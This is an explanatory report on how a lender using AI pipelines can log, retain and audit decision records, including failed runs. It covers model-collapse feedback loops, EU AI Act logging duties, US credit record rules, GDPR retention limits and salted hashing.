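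In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) trained chains of small language models on one another's output. The share of distinct word pairs in the models' text, a measure of variety, fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Mixing output from several models helped slightly when all the training data were artificial and made no difference when only half were. The share of artificial data mattered most. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that adding real data in every round can reduce the problem.

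A model's past outputs can influence its later ones even without further training. The lender's assessment model might look up ten similar past applications and find that eight ended in a decline. Those eight decisions are useful evidence if officers reached them independently, but if the same model recommended them all, they show only that it has been consistent. *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025) found that language models produced increasingly similar outputs when they retrieved text from a common store. It cautions that such convergence is neither good nor bad in itself.

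The lender can detect these loops only if each stored item has an origin label. The label should show whether a figure came from the applicant, an employer, an officer or a model, and identify the run and configuration version. If an officer edited a model's draft, the label should name both. The lender can then limit tests of new models to figures that people have verified against the documents, and calculate how much of its training data came from earlier models.

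Adding labels afterwards is difficult because a model's correct reading looks the same as a person's. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies for model collapse assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data or has labels. The lender also cannot label the data a supplier used to train a hosted model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that artificial text on the internet is indistinguishable from real text and will inevitably influence models trained on it.

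### Records for comparing decisions

To calculate joint failures, the lender must store each component's answer before the pipeline combines them. Suppose three models read a payslip as 2,100, 2,100 and 2,700, and the correct figure is 2,700. If the log contains only the pipeline's final answer of 2,100, nobody can later find out that one model was right. The record should also show whether a component received another's answer before giving its own, since a checker that has this answer may repeat it.

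The lender must also keep rejected candidates, such as drafts that a check blocked and answers that lost a vote. If it kept only the drafts that passed both checks, 50 of the 1,000 wrong drafts in the table would remain. Both checks missed all 50, so the checks would appear to fail together every time.

Totals from each organisation are not enough to detect convergence between them. If three lenders each decline 40% of the same applicants, the share declined by all three could be anything from 0% to 40%. Narrowing that range requires a common case identifier that links each person's applications. Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants between employers because pymetrics had given each person a unique identifier. Comparing rates for whole groups does not require linking individuals, but it can hide repeated rejections of the same people. In the 2022 study of homogenisation, results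 for racial groups were close to chance even where the same individuals failed repeatedly.

Each lender sees only its own decisions, so someone has to arrange a lawful comparison. Pymetrics gave the researchers access under an agreement that did not allow it to edit or veto their work. At their request, Pymetrics ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. This suggests that applying more widely would have helped, although few people can apply for hundreds of jobs.

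Lenders that cannot share applicants' data could each run the same invented loan files through their pipelines and give the results to an independent body, which could then calculate how often all the lenders wrongly decline the same file. Such a test would reveal shared errors only on the kinds of files it included and would not show how many real applicants the errors affect.

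## What the law requires and how privacy limits it

Data protection law restricts what lenders can share about real applicants, so they may have to compare their pipelines on invented files. The same law limits how long each lender can keep its own records, while other laws set minimum periods, and the lender has to choose deletion dates that satisfy both.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Most of the requirements in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, are for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, so the lender's pipeline would count as high-risk if the lender operated in the EU.

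Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to allow automatic logging throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to log events relevant to three purposes, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page.

| Purpose | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification | A new photo size makes the pipeline misread handwritten incomes |
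| Helping the provider monitor the system after sale | The developer compares failure rates across configuration versions |
| Helping the user monitor the system in operation | Officers override more recommendations than they did a month ago |

Article 12 specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera with a police database. These logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

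The Act distinguishes between the provider of a system and its user, the deployer. Under the definitions in law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a lender that builds a pipeline and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. A lender that buys a finished pipeline is normally only a deployer.

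Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the firm's control. Other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, can override them. Banks and other regulated financial firms must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

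Keeping traces for six months would have been enough for the 60-day silent failure in Wu's study, but it is short for lending. Suppose the pipeline starts to misread handwritten payslips on 1 March and the lender finds out on 1 December. If the lender deletes traces after six months, it will have lost those of every run before 1 June, including about 3,000 applications with handwritten documents. It would also delete each loan's trace six months before it had a full year of repayments to compare with the decision. The retention period must suit the system's purpose, so the law may require a credit pipeline to keep traces for longer than six months.

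Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market. An authority investigating an old system may find a full description of its design but no record of its decisions.

### Monitoring, incidents and dates

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies with the Act. The data may come from deployers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, requires the Commission to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with an optional template for providers, by 2 September 2027.

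Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident. If handwritten payslips are most common among workers from one ethnic minority, and the lost digits lead to wrongful declines, the fault might amount to unlawful discrimination. The lender would notice this only if it compared outcomes between groups.

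Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The lender could stop using configuration C-118 at once, but it should keep that version intact.

The logging duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and employment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 but does not mention Articles 72 and 73. Those two articles probably have little effect before the later dates, because they concern only high-risk systems and the rules that define such systems start on those same dates.

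Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender that relies on this exemption will need dated configuration versions to show that its pipeline has not changed.

### Whether Article 12 covers failed runs

Article 12 requires a system to record relevant "events" but does not define the term or mention failed runs, so whether failed runs must be recorded depends on how one reads the article's purposes.

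These purposes are a reason to log failed runs too. As in the earlier example, a log of only completed runs can hide how much worse the pipeline serves applicants with handwritten documents. A provider with only that log could not identify this risk, and identifying risks is the first purpose. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and a provider can hardly monitor that resilience without recording them.

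The wording gives some support to the opposite view, that providers need not log failed runs. Article 12 requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, which leaves the provider some discretion. In the one case where legislators listed the contents of a log, they included input data only for searches that led to a match. Suppose a system compares 10,000 faces with a database and finds 40 matches. The minimum list leaves out the other 9,960 images, so an investigator may be unable to find the people whom the system failed to recognise. If legislators left out unsuccessful searches there, they may not have meant the general rule to cover failed runs.

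The list gives that argument only limited support, because it is a minimum and legislators had a good privacy reason to leave out the faces of people the system did not match. It also requires the times of every use, whether or not the system found a match. It therefore supports storing less about unsuccessful cases, but not leaving them out of the log. The most convincing reading is that the log must show that a run failed, when it failed and why, while data protection law limits how much of the applicant's file the log contains. No authority has yet been able to enforce Article 12, so a lender that logs only completed runs is taking a legal risk.

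### ISO/IEC 24970

A new international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, covers failures more explicitly. The part of a draft reproduced in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a standards seller's page, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, the outcome of a user's request, signs of bias, model drift and human intervention. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the entry for an error must record the failed operation, any retries and fallbacks, and the steps taken to recover.

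The draft standard defines a software error as an erroneous result, which would include a misread income. But a system can log an error only if something detects it, so following the standard would not by itself reveal silent failures.

Organisations choose which events to log mainly by how much risk each event poses. The lender might decide that a two-second timeout without consequences needs no entry. Its technical documentation would have to justify that choice and describe how the system reacts to failures such as running out of log storage.

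Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) that the standard had reached the final draft stage. It is unclear whether ISO has published it since. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still describes the European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists the international text as a final draft.

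Publishing ISO/IEC 24970 would not make it binding. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, but only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. VDE identifies a separate European draft, EN 18229-1, as the logging standard intended for this role. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 but was at an earlier stage, the public enquiry, according to Smith. For now, the lender can use ISO/IEC 24970 as a checklist but not as proof of compliance.

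### US rules on unsuccessful applications

Older US rules state much more clearly that firms must keep records of unsuccessful cases. Under Regulation C, the CFPB's rule on mortgage data, covered lenders report the final action on every application, including those that did not lead to a loan. For a denial, the lender generally also reports up to four reasons, such as debt relative to income or information it could not verify. The lender must keep its annual register for at least three years.

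Regulation C has fields for the name of an automated underwriting system and its result, and "error" is one of the possible results. But these fields cover only systems developed by federal insurers, federal guarantors, or companies that bundle loans for sale to investors, so most lenders' own pipelines are excluded.

The register also records applications, not individual runs. If 300 runs crash and the lender reruns them successfully, the register contains 300 ordinary outcomes and no record of the crashes.

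Regulation B, which applies to credit more generally, requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the information used to evaluate them for 25 months after notifying the applicant of a decision or of missing information. The rule also covers withdrawn applications. A lender that knows it is under investigation for a violation must keep the records until the case is over.

Under an exception in the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that enters items from a written application into a computer system, and decides mechanically on those items alone, may keep only what it entered. In a case like run R-48213, a lender might rely on this exception to keep the income of 2,100 and discard the document that shows 2,700, which is evidence of the extraction error.

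Since 1 October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep automated-decision system data for four years, along with job applications and other personnel records. These data include anything used in or resulting from the system's use, as well as data used to customise it for an employer. The definition seems broad enough to cover a score that a recruiter overrode or a job application that crashed the system, but an employer can keep only what its system recorded.

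| Rule | Records | Minimum period | Unsuccessful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs | Six months | Not mentioned |
| Regulation B | Consumer credit applications, information used, notices | 25 months | Denied, incomplete, withdrawn |
| Regulation C | Annual mortgage register | Three years | Denied, incomplete, withdrawn, not accepted |
| California employment rules | Job applications, automated-decision system data | Four years | Within a broad definition |

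A company that sold one screening tool in both places could not use the AI Act's six-month minimum for its Californian customers.

### Limits under data protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation). It may keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the lender has to choose one for each type of record and be able to justify it. The lender may keep records for a while to find recurring errors, but not merely because they might be useful one day.

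Failed runs pose a particular privacy problem because their records often contain more raw data than those of successful runs. A successful extraction reduces a payslip to a few figures, but a crash can leave the whole document in an error report because the program stopped before removing unnecessary details. The records may even include the finances of someone who never applied for a loan, if the credit service returned the wrong person's debts.

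The lender can often keep only the part of a document that shows the error and delete the rest. To show that the model misread a handwritten 7, the lender needs a small crop of that figure, but not the name, address and account number on the same payslip. That crop would not show that the model had read the wrong line, so a reviewer should identify the type of failure before anyone deletes the full image.

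Applicants can ask the lender to erase their data, but the lender can refuse while the law requires it to keep the data or while it needs the data for a legal claim. After that, erasure can bias the records just as discarding failed runs does. Suppose a tenth of the applicants behind the 600 failed runs ask for erasure and nobody else does. The log would then contain 540 failures in 9,940 runs, a failure rate of 5.4% instead of 6%. The lender can prevent this bias by adding each run to anonymous monthly totals before it erases the details.

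To check for discrimination by comparing failure rates across ethnic groups, the lender needs some information about applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects as a special category of data. The amended AI Act allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends first. They also must not give other parties access to it, so an outside auditor might have to ask the lender to run the comparison and report only the totals.

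### Hashes of guessable values

Storing a hash instead of the text, as the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues does, protects privacy poorly when an outsider can guess the possible values. If the log contains the SHA-256 hash of a monthly income, someone who obtains the log can hash every whole number from 0 to 20,000 and look for a match. At ten million hashes per second, this takes about two milliseconds, and trying all one billion nine-digit identity numbers takes 100 seconds.

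A scanned payslip is much harder to guess from its hash, because there are so many possible images. But anyone who already has the same file can hash it and confirm that its owner applied for a loan.

The lender can prevent guessing by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it. It must store this value with the text and apart from the hash, because someone who has both the hash and the random value can guess as before. While the lender keeps the text and the random value, the hash is still personal data for the lender, which can link it to the applicant. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the text and the random value. The remaining hash no longer reveals the income, and the lender can leave it in the protected log without breaking the chain.

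### Keeping full content briefly and summaries for longer

The lender can monitor its decisions over the long term and still meet storage limits by giving each layer of the record its own deletion date. The periods below are examples for an EU lender. In the United States, Regulation B would require the lender to keep the applications themselves for 25 months.

| Layer | Contents | Period | Possible use |
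|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | Documents, prompts, model outputs | Six months, or until a complaint or investigation ends | Reread a payslip, rerun a step |
| Run record without names | Extracted and corrected figures, route, configuration version, reason code, outcome | Three years | Compare versions and groups, add repayment data |
| Monthly totals | Runs by document type, version and ending | No limit | Follow long-term drift |

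The run record remains personal data as long as the lender can match its identifier to an applicant. Monthly totals can identify people too. If only one applicant from a small town sent a handwritten payslip in March, a table by town and document type shows how that person's run ended. The lender can merge small groups to avoid this, but merging can hide errors that affect only those groups.

Once the lender deletes full content, it can no longer search old payslips for a fault it discovers later, or rerun the cases with a corrected step. It should therefore finish its random reviews well before the deletion date and store the reviewers' findings in the run record.

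The 200 reference cases for detecting drift come from real applicants, and the lender wants to reuse them for years, so they need separate treatment. The lender could ask those applicants for consent, or replace the files with invented ones that have the same handwriting and layout problems. Invented files protect privacy better, but they test only the problems someone thought to copy.

### Who may inspect the records

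The GDPR gives applicants a right to a copy of their personal data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the Finnish bank Pankki S that this can include the dates and purposes of staff searches in a customer's file. Customers can learn the names of the staff only if this is essential to exercising their rights. In a 2025 case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and held that a complex formula alone is not enough.

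Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a significant decision. Neither right gives applicants access to other people's runs, so an applicant can discover that the system misread their income but can't show that the error is systemic.

If a competent authority makes a reasoned request, providers must give it access to the automatically generated logs under their control. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority.

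The Commission's AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and order a firm to retain data. The systems it supervises include those built on a general-purpose model from the same developer. These could include an AI company's own recruitment tool, whereas national authorities generally supervise a bank's credit system. A retention order prevents further deletion but cannot restore logs that have already been deleted.

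Under the AI Act, providers of credit and employment systems assess their own compliance. The lender's pipeline can therefore go live without an outside audit, and an independent auditor's access depends on a contract.

The value of such an audit depends on that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Level 2 gives them more non-public information and a broader view of the organisation. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Some of them work for organisations, such as METR, that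 assess AI companies and could benefit from greater demand for audits.

The same distinction applies to a lender's records. An auditor who receives 500 traces selected by the lender has to trust that selection, and OpenAI's first selection for METR was far from complete. The auditor needs to trust the lender much less if they can search the log store and compare it with the intake database.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. At the lender, a finding about C-117's accuracy should expire when C-118 goes live.

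Different readers can also receive different versions of the same record. US regulators receive the full mortgage register, for example, while the public version leaves out credit scores and underwriting results and gives applicants' ages in ranges. Researchers can still compare denial rates, but they cannot fully check whether credit scores explain the differences.

### Records split between supplier and user

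If the lender buys a finished pipeline that the supplier hosts, each firm holds part of the evidence. The supplier's trace shows that the model read an income of 2,100 and recommended a decline. The lender's files show that an officer changed the income to 2,700 and that the borrower repaid. The supplier would count the run as a success, and the lender might not know which step went wrong. Because the AI Act's retention duties cover only logs under each firm's control, neither firm has to keep the whole record.

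The contract therefore has to settle who stores each field and for how long, and both firms should use the same run identifier. The contract should give the lender the right to export traces, including after it ends. It should also require the lender to report overrides and confirmed errors, since the supplier needs them for its own monitoring under Article 72. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

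If the lender builds the pipeline itself on a hosted model, it must save each request and response as the call takes place, because it can't expect the model supplier to still have them when a complaint arrives three months later. Suppliers often delete customers' inputs and outputs within weeks, and some offer zero retention, under which they normally store nothing after returning the answer. These policies protect applicants by leaving fewer copies of their payslips.
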